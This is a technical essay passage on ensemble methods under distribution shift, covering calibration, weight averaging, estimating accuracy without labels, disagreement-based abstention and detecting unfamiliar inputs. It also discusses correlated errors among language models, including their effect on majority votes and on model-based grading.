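| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Member 2 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Member 3 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

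All three members are wrong, and a vote would pick "dog", but the average picks "cat" because the errors are spread over different classes and "cat" is a close second for every member. If member 2 had favoured "dog" as strongly as member 1 did, the average would be wrong too. With two classes, averaging cannot correct an error that every member makes, because probabilities that are all below one half have an average below one half. If every member ranks the true class first, the average does too, whatever the number of classes.

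Yong Lin and others use this effect to explain gains under distribution shift in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024). A spurious feature, such as a drain or a background, predicts the label in training but not in general. If one member relies on the sofa and another on the snow, an unusual photograph can lead them to different wrong answers. Each spurious feature then has less influence on the members' average than on the member that uses it. On this account, combining members can help even if none has learned to ignore spurious features.

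Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues counted such rescues on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Averaging rescued 94 of 7,154 joint failures (1.3%) for two ResNet-50 networks, 190 of 6,246 (3.0%) for networks of different designs, and 355 of 5,192 (6.8%) for ResNet-50 with CLIP-S. These rates are approximate, since the accuracies and disagreement reported for the first pair imply about 9,800 joint failures among 50,000 photographs, rather than 7,154. Even for the third pair, the reduction in joint failures mattered more than the rescues.

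The bounds on vote error in earlier sections don't cover these cases, so anyone testing an ensemble that averages probabilities should measure its accuracy directly. They can also count rescues, which are the rows where the ensemble is right even though every member is wrong.

### Combining a standard and a robust model

Training methods that make a classifier more robust often lower its accuracy on in-distribution data. A standard model may therefore be better on that data, while a robust model is better under a shift. Ananya Kumar and others showed in 2022 that averaging the two after calibrating each can keep both strengths. A correctness table for such a pair shows how often one model is right while the other is wrong, but it omits their confidence, which determines the answer the average picks.

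Suppose an X-ray from a new scanner shows no pneumonia. The robust model puts the probability of pneumonia at 0.20, but the standard model puts it at 0.99 because of the change in scanner. The average is 0.595, so the ensemble wrongly predicts pneumonia. If calibration lowers the standard model's overconfident estimate to 0.70, the average becomes 0.45 and the prediction is correct.

Calibration uses in-distribution data, because nobody has labels from the shift yet. It can be inexact under the shift. In a two-class problem, when the two models disagree, the correct model's predicted probability only has to be further from one half than the wrong model's in most cases. This condition fails if the shift reverses how a feature the standard model relies on relates to the label. For example, if the new hospital puts drains in patients with healthy lungs, a standard model that learned to recognise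 drains will be confidently wrong.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also found that their pairs needed calibration to perform best. After calibration, equal weights worked about as well as any others. Giving ResNet-50 more weight on classes from nature and CLIP-S more on man-made objects corrected the classification of fewer than 15 additional photographs.

### Averaging weights instead of answers

Running twenty networks on every input takes a lot of compute. Weight averaging avoids this by averaging each weight across several trained networks to produce a single network. Unlike in a vote, the members never answer separately, and their correctness table doesn't determine what the averaged network will answer. For example, two networks can behave identically but have their internal units in a different order. Averaging their weights could produce a useless network, even though a vote between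 them would give the same answers as either one alone.

Averaging networks' weights usually works if the networks start from the same pretrained weights and stay close enough that networks with weights between theirs are also accurate. But a shared start limits how different they can become. *Model Ratatouille* (Ramé, Ahuja and colleagues, 2023) therefore first trains copies of one pretrained network on different auxiliary tasks, then trains each copy on the target task and averages the weights. If others have already published the auxiliary networks, this takes no more compute than an ordinary search over training settings, which also involves many runs.

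They measured diversity with a version of the Q-statistic that rises when two networks fail on different examples. In their main test, they trained on clip art, product pictures and photographs of everyday objects from the OfficeHome dataset, and used its artworks as the shifted data. Pairs of networks first trained on different auxiliary tasks were more diverse than pairs with the same training history, and remained so throughout training on the target task. In more diverse pairs, the network made by averaging the two sets of weights had a larger gain in accuracy over the mean of the two networks.

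This is a sound use of Q because all of these pairs were evaluated on the same test set. Ramé and colleagues also found less diversity on in-distribution data than on the artworks, and they use this to explain why averaging gained less on the in-distribution data. That comparison is less secure because Q also depends on how many inputs are easy.

The table shows mean accuracy over five collections, with each domain used in turn as the shifted test set. All methods drew on 20 training runs.

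| | Same start | Different auxiliary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One network, selected on in-distribution data | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| Average of 20 networks' predictions | 67.2% | 67.8% |
| One network with averaged weights | 67.6% | 68.1% |

Auxiliary tasks improved both weight averaging and prediction averaging by about half a point. Weight averaging did as well as prediction averaging and took a twentieth of the computation to run. It has been less dependable in other tests. In Rubinstein and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-A, averaging the weights of five SED members scored 40.3%, compared with 43.0% for averaging their predictions. With five members trained from different random starts, weight averaging scored 36.7%, which was worse than a single network. Ramé and colleagues also found that weight averaging failed when one network had first trained on microscope images of cells and the target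 task was also far from the original pretraining.

### Choosing on one shift and testing on another

Selecting members by in-distribution accuracy can remove those that would improve accuracy under a shift. Ramé and colleagues used a greedy method that adds a network to the average only if it helps on in-distribution data. On photographs of wild animals from new camera locations, this gave 49.2% accuracy, while averaging all 20 networks gave 51.8%. The greedy method did slightly better on some other collections. Still, a builder who wants better accuracy under shift should choose members on shifted data and test the choice on a different shift.

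1. Obtain labelled samples from at least two shifted sources, such as two hospitals that supplied no training data. Use one for choosing and lock the other away. Two strengths of the same blur are too similar to count as different shifts.
2. Collect candidates in order of effort. Start with the strongest available networks, then add some of similar accuracy with other pretraining data or objectives. Train members to disagree only if these still fail together too often.
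3. If a method needs unlabelled data for disagreement, don't take them from the locked source.
4. Calibrate each candidate on in-distribution data.
5. On the choosing shift, rank the possible ensembles by mean double fault. Then measure the combined accuracy of the most promising ones, because double fault misses both confidence and rescues.
6. Discard any ensemble whose in-distribution accuracy is below a limit set beforehand, and take the most accurate of the rest.
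7. Freeze that ensemble and test it once on the locked source against a larger single model, with paired intervals.

In the following constructed example, the limit for in-distribution accuracy is 93%.

| | In-distribution | Hospital for choosing | Hospital for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger single model | 94.0% | 80.0% | 79.0% |
| Three random starts of one design | 93.8% | 80.5% | not tested |
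| Three networks with different pretraining data | 93.5% | 84.0% | 81.5% |
| Three networks trained to disagree | 91.0% | 84.5% | not tested |

Among the ensembles, the random starts have the best in-distribution accuracy. The networks trained to disagree do best on the shift used for choosing, but they don't meet the limit, so the builder takes the ones with different pretraining data. Their gain over the larger model is 4.0 points at the first hospital and 2.5 at the second. Some shrinkage is normal, because the builder chose the ensemble partly for its luck at the first hospital and partly for strengths that don't help at the second, so 2.5 points is the better estimate for a third hospital.

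If the ensemble fails at the second hospital, the builder can't use those results to choose another ensemble and then test it there. The second hospital's data would have helped choose the new ensemble, so the test would need a third source. With only two sources, the builder can also swap their roles and repeat the procedure. If the two rounds produce different ensembles, the choice depends on the particular shift, and a simple ensemble of the strongest networks may be safer.

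## Judging an ensemble when shifted data have no labels

A hospital with a new scanner may collect thousands of X-rays before anyone labels one. Without labels, nobody can count an ensemble's coincident failures, but a builder can still measure disagreement among its members. The builder can use that disagreement to estimate how often the members are wrong, to withhold an answer when they split, or to flag inputs that belong to no known class.

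The mean member error is at least half the mean disagreement, because the disagreement-error ratio can't exceed 2. Disagreement gives no upper bound on the error, because members can agree on a wrong answer. In the constructed three-member example, disagreement of 13.3% under shift B guarantees a mean error of at least 6.7%, but the actual mean error is 30%.

### Disagreement between two training runs

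Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that two networks of the same design, trained separately, tend to disagree on about as many inputs as each gets wrong. They trained each design twice on the same data, changing only the random initial weights or the order of the examples, and compared the two networks' answers on new inputs. In one test, ResNet-18 networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs had a mean error of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of the test photographs. The error of such pairs was typically between 1 and 1.3 times their disagreement.

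In a two-class problem, if disagreement equaled error, each network would repeat half of the other's errors. This equality does not always hold. Theisen and colleagues measured disagreement-error ratios below 1 for networks that fit their training data perfectly, so disagreement understates the error in those cases.

Jiang and colleagues prove that, averaged over training runs, the disagreement between two runs equals the error of one run if the runs are jointly calibrated. Joint calibration means that when a given share of runs choose a class, the same share of those inputs belong to it. Suppose that for each X-ray in some group, 80% of all runs answer "pneumonia" and the rest answer "no pneumonia". Two random runs then disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If the runs are calibrated, 80% of these patients have pneumonia. A random run errs with probability 0.2 on those who have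 it and 0.8 on the others, so its error rate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, the same as the disagreement.

If only 50% of the patients in such a group have pneumonia on the new scanner but the runs' predictions stay the same, the error rate rises to 0.50 while disagreement stays at 0.32. Calibration also requires that whenever all runs make the same prediction, that prediction is correct, so the theorem excludes by assumption the failures that every run shares.

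Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular, because checking calibration on new data requires labels, and anyone who has labels can measure the error directly. They tested 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration worsened as disagreement increased and was worse on the shifted CINIC-10 photographs than on the original test set. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the point about labels in their caveats.

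The evidence under shift is mixed. Jiang and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet-50 networks on one of four kinds of picture (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the others. With pretrained networks, disagreement was close to the error in all but three combinations, which a builder could not have identified without labels: photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches and sketches to photographs.

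### Agreement-on-the-Line

A later method builds on the pattern behind effective robustness, where single models' accuracy on shifted data often follows a line when plotted against their in-distribution accuracy. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found that agreement between pairs of neural networks, plotted the same way, often follows nearly the same line. Agreement is the share of inputs on which both networks give the same answer, so fitting its line requires no labels from the shifted data.

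1. Collect at least three networks, preferably many more, and measure their accuracy on labelled in-distribution data.
2. Measure the agreement of every pair on in-distribution data and on the unlabelled shifted data.
3. Convert all these percentages with the probit function, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. It turns 50% into 0 and 90% into 1.28, and makes the relation straighter.
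4. Fit a line that predicts shifted agreement from in-distribution agreement. If the fit is poor, stop.
5. Apply the line to each network's in-distribution accuracy and convert the result back to a percentage.

For CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial fog, the agreement line had a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. For a network with 90% in-distribution accuracy, this line gives 0.870 × 1.28 − 0.239 = 0.876, which converts to an estimated 80.9% accuracy on the foggy photographs. The line through the measured accuracies gives 80.0%, so the estimate is about one point too high.

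Baek and colleagues call this version ALine-S. Their more accurate version, ALine-D, also uses the shifted agreement of the particular networks. For each pair, with a as the slope of the agreement line and every percentage converted by the probit function,

mean shifted accuracy = shifted agreement + a × (mean in-distribution accuracy − in-distribution agreement).

Solving these equations for all pairs together gives an estimate for each network. The table compares the average error of these estimates, in percentage points, with that of two other methods. One counts the predictions whose confidence exceeds a threshold chosen on in-distribution data, and the other takes disagreement as the error. R² measures how well the agreement line fits, where 1 is a perfect fit.

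| Shifted data | R² | ALine-D | Confidence threshold | Disagreement as error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.996 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.996 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Satellite photographs (fMoW) | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Cancer tissue (Camelyon17) | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 6.8 |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |

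The method does badly on the last two sets, but the low R² is a warning sign that can be computed without labels. A high R² doesn't guarantee accurate estimates, however. On CIFAR-10.2, a second re-collection of CIFAR-10, the agreement line fits almost perfectly, but the estimates are still off by 3.9 points because the agreement and accuracy lines have different slopes. The two lines also matched only for neural networks. For random forests and other classifiers, agreement often followed a line, but a different one from accuracy.

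The ALine-D formula would fail completely under shift B. The three members agree on 87.0% of inputs in-distribution and 86.7% under shift B. They are too alike for a slope to be fitted, but any slope from 0 to 1 gives an estimated accuracy between 86.7% and 89.7%, when the true accuracy is 70%. Under shift A, where the members' failures stay as spread out as before, the formula gives 61% to 67%, which is much closer to the true 70%. No theorem rules out a shift like B. The match between the accuracy and agreement lines is an observed regularity, and a flaw that misleads all networks alike would break it, though the agreement line might still fit well.

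Networks fine-tuned from a single pretrained model are a harder case because they start out so similar. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tests three ways of making them differ: a random final layer, a different order of the training data, and a different random tenth of the data. Only random final layers reliably made the two lines match. With the other two methods, the networks agreed too much on shifted data, so the estimated accuracy was too high. On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, the ALine-D estimates were off by 15% of the true value with random final layers, 37% with reordered data, and 36% with random subsets.

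The same paper finds that language models with different pretraining data can be combined for this estimate. This is less certain for image models, because those with different pretraining data can have the same in-distribution accuracy but different shifted accuracy, and then no single line fits. Such models were among the most useful ensemble members in the previous section, so the estimate may work poorly for the best image ensembles.

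*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods for estimating performance without labels, including one based on agreement, on 29 shifted data sets with 1,444 trained models. Most methods did well on artificial corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts. A low estimate is still a good reason to investigate, but a high one is weak evidence that the ensemble is safe to use on a new scanner.

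### Withholding an answer when members disagree

An ensemble can be set to answer only when all its members agree and to pass every other input to a person. The table applies this rule to the constructed example.

| | In-distribution | Shift A | Shift B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs with a unanimous answer | 80.5% | 41.5% | 80.0% |
| Unanimous answers that are wrong | 2.5% | 14.5% | 25.0% |
| Vote's errors that go to a person instead | 69% | 69% | 33% |

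Under shift A, the share of unanimous answers halves, so the staff who handle split cases would notice at once. Under shift B, they would receive as many cases as before, even though the error rate among the automatic answers rose tenfold. The builder can't detect a failure that all members share by measuring agreement, however many unlabelled inputs they collect.

*Coupled or Independent?* (2026) puts a number on this limit for medical image systems in which a tool retrieves similar labelled images and a second component gives the final answer. Because two wrong answers in a two-class problem are always identical, comparing the two components' answers detects a share of the failures equal to

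inputs on which exactly one is wrong / inputs on which at least one is wrong.

This ratio is the pair's CFD. For a pair of members in the constructed example, it falls from 79% in-distribution to 36% under shift B. Calculating it requires labels, so a builder can't tell from unlabelled data how many errors the comparison misses. With more than two classes the limit is looser, because members that are wrong in different ways also disagree. Training members to disagree could also expose some shared errors, but it would make them disagree on inputs that every member would otherwise have got right.

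The formula uses only final answers, and comparing confidence or internal features may reveal more. *Great Models Think Alike* (2023) describes such a comparison between an ordinary image classifier and CLIP, a model trained on pictures with text. For each test photograph, both networks rank the training photographs by similarity, and the score is high if the rankings match. In a test with an ImageNet classifier, photographs with higher scores were more often classified correctly. The score could plausibly help decide which answers to withhold, but the correlation doesn't show how many errors remain among the highest-scoring photographs.

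### Flagging inputs of no known class

When an input belongs to no known class, such as a bicycle shown to a classifier for cars and trucks, the useful response is a warning. Disagreement could provide it if members diverge on unfamiliar inputs. The usual measure for this purpose is mutual information:

mutual information = entropy of the averaged probabilities − average entropy of the members' probabilities.

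Entropy is the sum of −p log p over the classes, and is highest when all classes are equally probable. Suppose one member gives "car" 0.9 and "truck" 0.1, and another gives the reverse. Their average is 0.5 for each class, with an entropy of 0.693 nats, while each member's own entropy is 0.325. The mutual information is the difference, 0.368. If both members instead give each class 0.5, the entropy of the average is still 0.693, but the mutual information is 0, because it measures only confident disagreement and excludes doubt that the members share.

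In *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) tested the idea with five ResNet-50 networks. The familiar inputs were photographs from 200 ImageNet classes, and the unfamiliar ones came from nine other sets, ranging from plants and animals to colonoscopy images. The table gives the average error rate on one group when the threshold classifies 95% of the other correctly, so lower is better.

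| Score | Single network | Five networks |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | – | 78.8% |
| Entropy, averaged over members | 62.1% | 57.5% |
| Energy, averaged over members | 47.7% | 43.4% |

Mutual information did worse than the entropy of a single network, scoring 59% against 90% on iNaturalist, the set of plants and animals. This is because every member's prediction is uncertain on most unfamiliar images, so the members can't disagree confidently. At a given level of average entropy, mutual information was much the same for familiar and unfamiliar images, which agrees with what Abe and colleagues found for the variance of predictions. The exception was ImageNet-O, whose images were chosen because a ResNet classifies them confidently. Mutual information was the best score there because the members made confident predictions that contradicted each other.

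Ensembles still helped when Xia and Bouganis averaged a score that already worked for single networks. They attribute this to the usual benefit of an ensemble, because each member makes some errors in separating familiar from unfamiliar images, and the members' errors are partly on different images. The choice of score mattered more than the use of an ensemble. A single network with the energy score, which is computed from the raw outputs before they become probabilities, outperformed five networks with entropy.

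More recent results look better for ensembles. Quint (2026), in *Perturb and Correct*, builds members from one trained network by randomly changing the weights of a hidden layer, then refitting the next layer so that its outputs on familiar data stay almost the same. The members should agree where familiar data constrain them but can differ elsewhere. One test used a CIFAR-10 network, with CIFAR-100 and similar pictures as unfamiliar inputs. The method's error rate on the same kind of measure was 33.1%, compared with 40.4% for a deep ensemble of five. Building the members added at most about 100 seconds to a training time of more than two hours.

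These results don't overturn those of Xia and Bouganis, because Quint's image tests use the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which includes uncertainty that the members share. On ImageNet, a score that needs no ensemble also did better than Quint's ensemble. The score measures how far an image lies from the training images in the network's internal features. It ranked a random unfamiliar image above a random familiar one 79% of the time for similar classes and 93% for dissimilar ones, compared with 76% and 88% for the ensemble.

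Quint also tested the method on predicting the movements of simulated robots. In one study, uncertainty separated familiar from unfamiliar movements almost perfectly for three robots, but for a humanoid robot it was higher for the familiar movement about two thirds of the time. According to Quint's analysis, this can happen when the effect of the random changes on a new input is predictable from their effect on familiar data. The refitted layer then cancels the effect on the new input too, and the members agree however unfamiliar the input is.

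### What a small labelled sample adds

Labelling a few hundred shifted inputs reveals errors that no amount of unlabelled data can. Under shift B, the most valuable labels are for inputs on which all members agree, because that is where the additional errors occur.

1. Draw a large random sample of inputs from the new source, with one X-ray per patient. Run the frozen ensemble on it and separate unanimous from split inputs.
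2. Pick inputs at random within each group for labelling.
3. Have experts label them without seeing the ensemble's answers, which could sway them. Decide beforehand how to count cases they can't settle.
4. Calculate the vote's error rate in each group and weight it by the group's share of the large sample.

Suppose experts label 200 inputs with unanimous votes and 200 with split votes under shift B, and find 50 errors in the unanimous group and 100 in the split group. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of all inputs gives an estimated vote error of 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 50% = 30%, with a 95% interval of about ±5 percentage points.

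The next table shows how precisely a sample estimates the error rate of unanimous answers. The limits come from Wilson intervals, which remain usable when errors are few.

| Unanimous answers labelled | 95% interval if 2.5% are wrong | 95% interval if 25% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.4% to 12.9% | 14.2% to 40.2% |
| 200 | 1.1% to 5.7% | 19.5% to 31.4% |
| 1,000 | 1.7% to 3.7% | 22.4% to 27.8% |

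Forty labels are enough to detect a failure as large as the one under shift B, but far too few to confirm that the error rate is still 2.5%. Even if all 40 answers are right, the true error rate could be as high as 7.2% at 95% confidence.

Measuring the ensemble's gain over a baseline requires labels only for inputs on which the vote and the baseline differ, because on the rest both are right or both are wrong. For the gain over the mean member, these are the split inputs, on which the members disagree. If the builder has run the ensemble on 1,000 unlabelled inputs from shift B and the members split on 200, labelling those 200 gives the gain to within 0.9 points, as precisely as labelling all 1,000. Measuring the gain over a larger single model requires labels for the inputs on which that model and the vote differ.

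This shortcut works for accuracy but can fail for other scores, according to *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (2026). F1 is twice the number of correctly flagged cases, divided by the number flagged plus the number of actual cases. Suppose classifier A flags ten X-rays for pneumonia, and B flags the same ten plus ten more. If four of B's extra ten show pneumonia, A is more accurate whatever the other labels are. Suppose also that no unflagged X-ray shows pneumonia. If the ten shared flags are all correct, A also has the higher F1, 0.83 to 0.82. If only five are correct, B has the higher F1, 0.62 to 0.53. The F1 ranking depends on labels for inputs where the classifiers agree, unless both flag the same number of inputs.

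*SynthAVE* (2026) reports an audit of 400 cases, from online shops' product data, in which an automatic labelling system agreed with the majority vote of several language models. An expert rejected 12 of them, or 3.0% (95% interval 1.3% to 4.7%), and was unsure about six more. Counting those six as errors raises the rate to 4.5%.

In the audit, the expert saw the majority's answer while judging it, which may have made rejection less likely. The 3.0% is also a plain average over 100 unanimous cases and 300 with a divided vote. Estimating the error rate for the whole collection would require weighting each group by its share of the collection.

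## Measuring shared errors among language models

Several language models form a classifier ensemble when they vote on a label, as they did in the audit of online shops' product data. On a multiple-choice question, a tester can take the option the model gives the highest probability, or let the model write an answer and read the choice from it. A model that judges text sorts it into classes such as "correct" and "incorrect". Correctness tables and double faults therefore apply to language models as they do to image networks.

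The way language models are built gives good reason to expect coincident failure. Developers train on much the same web pages, so their models can all learn the same widespread misconception. Models from one company often share data and methods, and some developers start from a network that another has published. A model trained on text that another model wrote can also pick up that model's errors.

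### How often two models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models on three datasets. Two contain multiple-choice results from public leaderboards, one run by the model-sharing site Hugging Face and the other, HELM, by Stanford. For each pair of models, the paper calculates how often their answers matched on the questions both got wrong.

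| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Mean match rate | 42.3% | 60% |
| Match rate if wrong answers were random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Pairs above the random rate | 100% | 97.5% |

The random rates differ because a HELM question has three wrong options and most of the Hugging Face questions have nine.

Kim and colleagues then used regression to find what predicts the match rate. On the Hugging Face data, the rate was 6.6 points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. On HELM, a shared company added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. The regression predicts a match rate of 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. Some pairs matched unexpectedly often. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's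 palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no published connection between the two models.

A high match rate doesn't show that two models often fail together. Two models with 10% error could have a match rate of 60% whether they are both wrong on 1% of questions or on 10%. Tempting wrong options also raise the match rate, as easily confused image classes do. If one of three wrong options attracts 70% of wrong answers and the others attract 20% and 10%, independent models match 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54% of the time when both are wrong. Much of the 60% on HELM could therefore come from tempting options rather than from anything the developers share. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

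### A chance-adjusted measure of similarity

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure called CAPA, short for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. It extends error consistency, the pairwise kappa that records only whether each answer is right. Let p₁(o) and p₂(o) be the probabilities that two models give to option o, and let p̄₁ and p̄₂ be the average probabilities that they give to the right option. Then

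- observed agreement = the average over questions of the sum of p₁(o) × p₂(o) over all options;
- chance agreement = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × the average of 1/(number of options − 1);
- CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A tester who has only the models' answers can assign a probability of 1 to the option a model chose and 0 to the others. Suppose members A and B from the 30-input example are language models answering four-option questions. They are both right on 14 questions and both wrong on 8.

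| Shared failures with the same wrong answer | Error consistency | CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| 0 of 8 | 0.44 | 0.09 |

With two options, CAPA calculated from answers alone equals error consistency.

Using probabilities keeps CAPA from exaggerating small differences between models. If one model gives an option 51% and another gives it 49%, they choose different answers to a two-option question, but their observed agreement is about one half instead of zero. But CAPA can also be low for two models that always choose the same answers as each other. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.6 on every two-option question. Its observed agreement with an exact copy of itself is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Chance agreement is also 0.52, so CAPA is 0.

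### Do errors grow more alike as models improve?

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy. They calculated each model's average CAPA with the other models in its group, excluding those from the same developer because one may be derived from another. CAPA rose clearly with accuracy on both MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and problem solving, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

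Accurate models fail mainly on hard questions, which might have more tempting wrong options, but Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. Greater confidence could also raise CAPA without any change in the answers, but other similarity measures showed the same trend. Kim and colleagues' regressions also show it, although their Hugging Face results come from the same leaderboard, so their HELM results are the more independent confirmation.

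The claim therefore holds for these models on these benchmarks. It rests on a comparison of stronger and weaker models released before spring 2025, so it may not hold for later generations. Models with more similar errors can also fail together less often if they make fewer errors overall. Two models with 40% error that fail independently will fail together on 16% of questions. If two models have 10% error and one repeats 80% of the other's errors, they fail together on 8%. Voting helps the second pair less, but its models are still much safer to use.

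Shared errors also distort grading by language models. Suppose a judge that is right on 80% of questions grades a model that is right on 70%, and accepts any answer that matches its own. Both are right on 65% of questions and both are wrong on 15%, including 9% where they give the same wrong answer. The judge accepts 65% + 9% = 74% of the model's answers, 4 points more than it should. A model more accurate than the judge tends to get too low a score, because the judge rejects right answers to questions it gets wrong itself. Kim and colleagues found this pattern on HELM. Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges they tested gave higher scores to more similar models, even after adjusting for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model that was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice version.

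### Where adding models stops helping

If the members of an ensemble are independent and each is right more than half the time, the error of their majority vote falls towards zero as the ensemble grows. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculate the level at which it stops falling when failures are correlated. In their model, each question has an easiness U that is the same for all members, and each member has independent luck ξ. Both are standard normal. A member fails if √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × ξ is below the threshold that makes its error rate ε.

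In a very large ensemble, luck averages out. The majority is then wrong whenever U is below the threshold divided by √ρ, so the ensemble's error approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. No other combining rule can do better in this model. With ε = 25% and ρ = 0.55, the limit is 18%. This ρ is larger than the correlation in a correctness table, which would be about 0.35 here, with each member repeating half of another's errors.

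Turkmen and colleagues measured an average ρ of 0.55 among twelve models on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. They had turned each question into two yes-or-no questions, one proposing the right answer and the other a wrong answer. They used part of the data to learn the most likely answer for each pattern of member outputs, and tested the resulting rule on the rest.

Their selection method adds the model that contributes the most information beyond those already chosen. On MedMCQA, it did best with five models, which had an error of 16.3%, compared with about 16.9% for the best single model. If the five had failed independently, a majority vote would have had an error of 7.0%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, six models had an error of 14.1%, compared with 15.0% for the best single model and about 5% expected if the six had failed independently.

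Choosing the five most accurate models on MedMCQA gave 17.0%, because four of them came from OpenAI. The ρ between models was 0.7 to 0.8 within the same company and 0.4 to 0.5 across different companies. But a method that mainly avoided overlap picked weak models and also did worse. The successful ensembles combined strong models from different companies, which agrees with the advice to select image networks for accuracy first.

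### Polling for truth

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) polled five open models on yes-or-no questions covering common sense, facts, expert knowledge and forecasts, taking 25 answers from each model. They compared a majority vote with four other rules, such as weighting answers by the models' reported confidence, and found that no rule consistently beat a single answer.

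Sampling repeated answers from one model adds little diversity. As more answers accumulate, the vote converges on the model's most common answer, whether or not it is correct. Raising the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, from 0.7 to 1.0 changed the most common answer for only 2.9% of model-question pairs.

On the expert questions, which came from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy was 5.7%, whereas guessing would give 50%. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues see this as evidence of a systematic bias toward wrong answers. The selection of questions could explain part of it, since a benchmark built from questions that models fail will contain many of their shared errors. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, models gave the same wrong answer in 53% of cases where several of them failed. This is more striking than a similar rate on multiple-choice questions,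 because a mathematics problem has far more possible wrong answers.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 84.3% accuracy for a vote among 15 models and 90.5% for the best single model. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Fifteen models with independent errors and an average accuracy of only 70% would reach about 95% by majority vote, so weak members alone are unlikely to explain why the vote did worse than the best model.

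At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. This is poor evidence that the models collectively know the answers, although the paper treats it as a sign that they do. If the questions have four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

### One geometric mistake in many programs

Most of the failures in the 2026 repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment came from one geometric mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Ron and colleagues found that many programs calculated the circle passing through all three points. If the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle, a smaller circle also contains them, so these programs sometimes wrongly concluded that the points didn't fit.

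The mistake occurred in all three programming languages and in programs from several agent systems. Using different agent systems made identical failures only slightly less common. Among pairs of programs that both failed at least once, 65% of pairs from the same system failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different systems.

If failures were independent, a vote of three programs would fail on average about 0.3 times per million inputs, but the actual average was 131. The same average would result if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, because 31% of all possible triples would contain at least two of those 18. A single mistake shared by these programs could therefore account for almost all the failures that voting left uncorrected.

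One specification can't show how common such mistakes are in other software. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) examines the question across 224 programming problems, twelve models, five languages and three ways of prompting. This design can separate the influence of the model from that of the language and the prompt, which helps a builder decide which of them to vary.

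### Shared error in simulated surveys

In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) measured shared error in numerical estimates. Six language models answered 60 survey questions as if they were random people from each of 12 countries. Zerhoudi then compared the share of simulated people who chose each option with the share in real surveys.

Errors common to all six models made up 58% of the total error variance (95% interval 53% to 65%), and averaging the models' estimates can't remove them. If the models' errors were independent, unbiased and equally large, averaging six estimates would leave only a sixth of the variance, or 17%. Disagreement among the models doesn't reveal the common errors either.

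About two thirds of the common error was the same across countries, and this part cancels when a researcher subtracts one country's estimate from another's. Zerhoudi estimated this part for each question from real answers in seven countries and subtracted it from the estimates for the other five, which reduced their average error from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points.

The next table compares the results with independence. It gives the error left after combining as a share of the baseline's error.

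| What was combined | Baseline | Error left | Error left under independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five models, MedMCQA | Best model | 96% | 41% |
| Six models, MMLU | Best model | 94% | 34% |
| Three generated programs | Mean program | 34% | 0.1% |
| Six survey estimates, squared error | Mean model | 58% | 17% |

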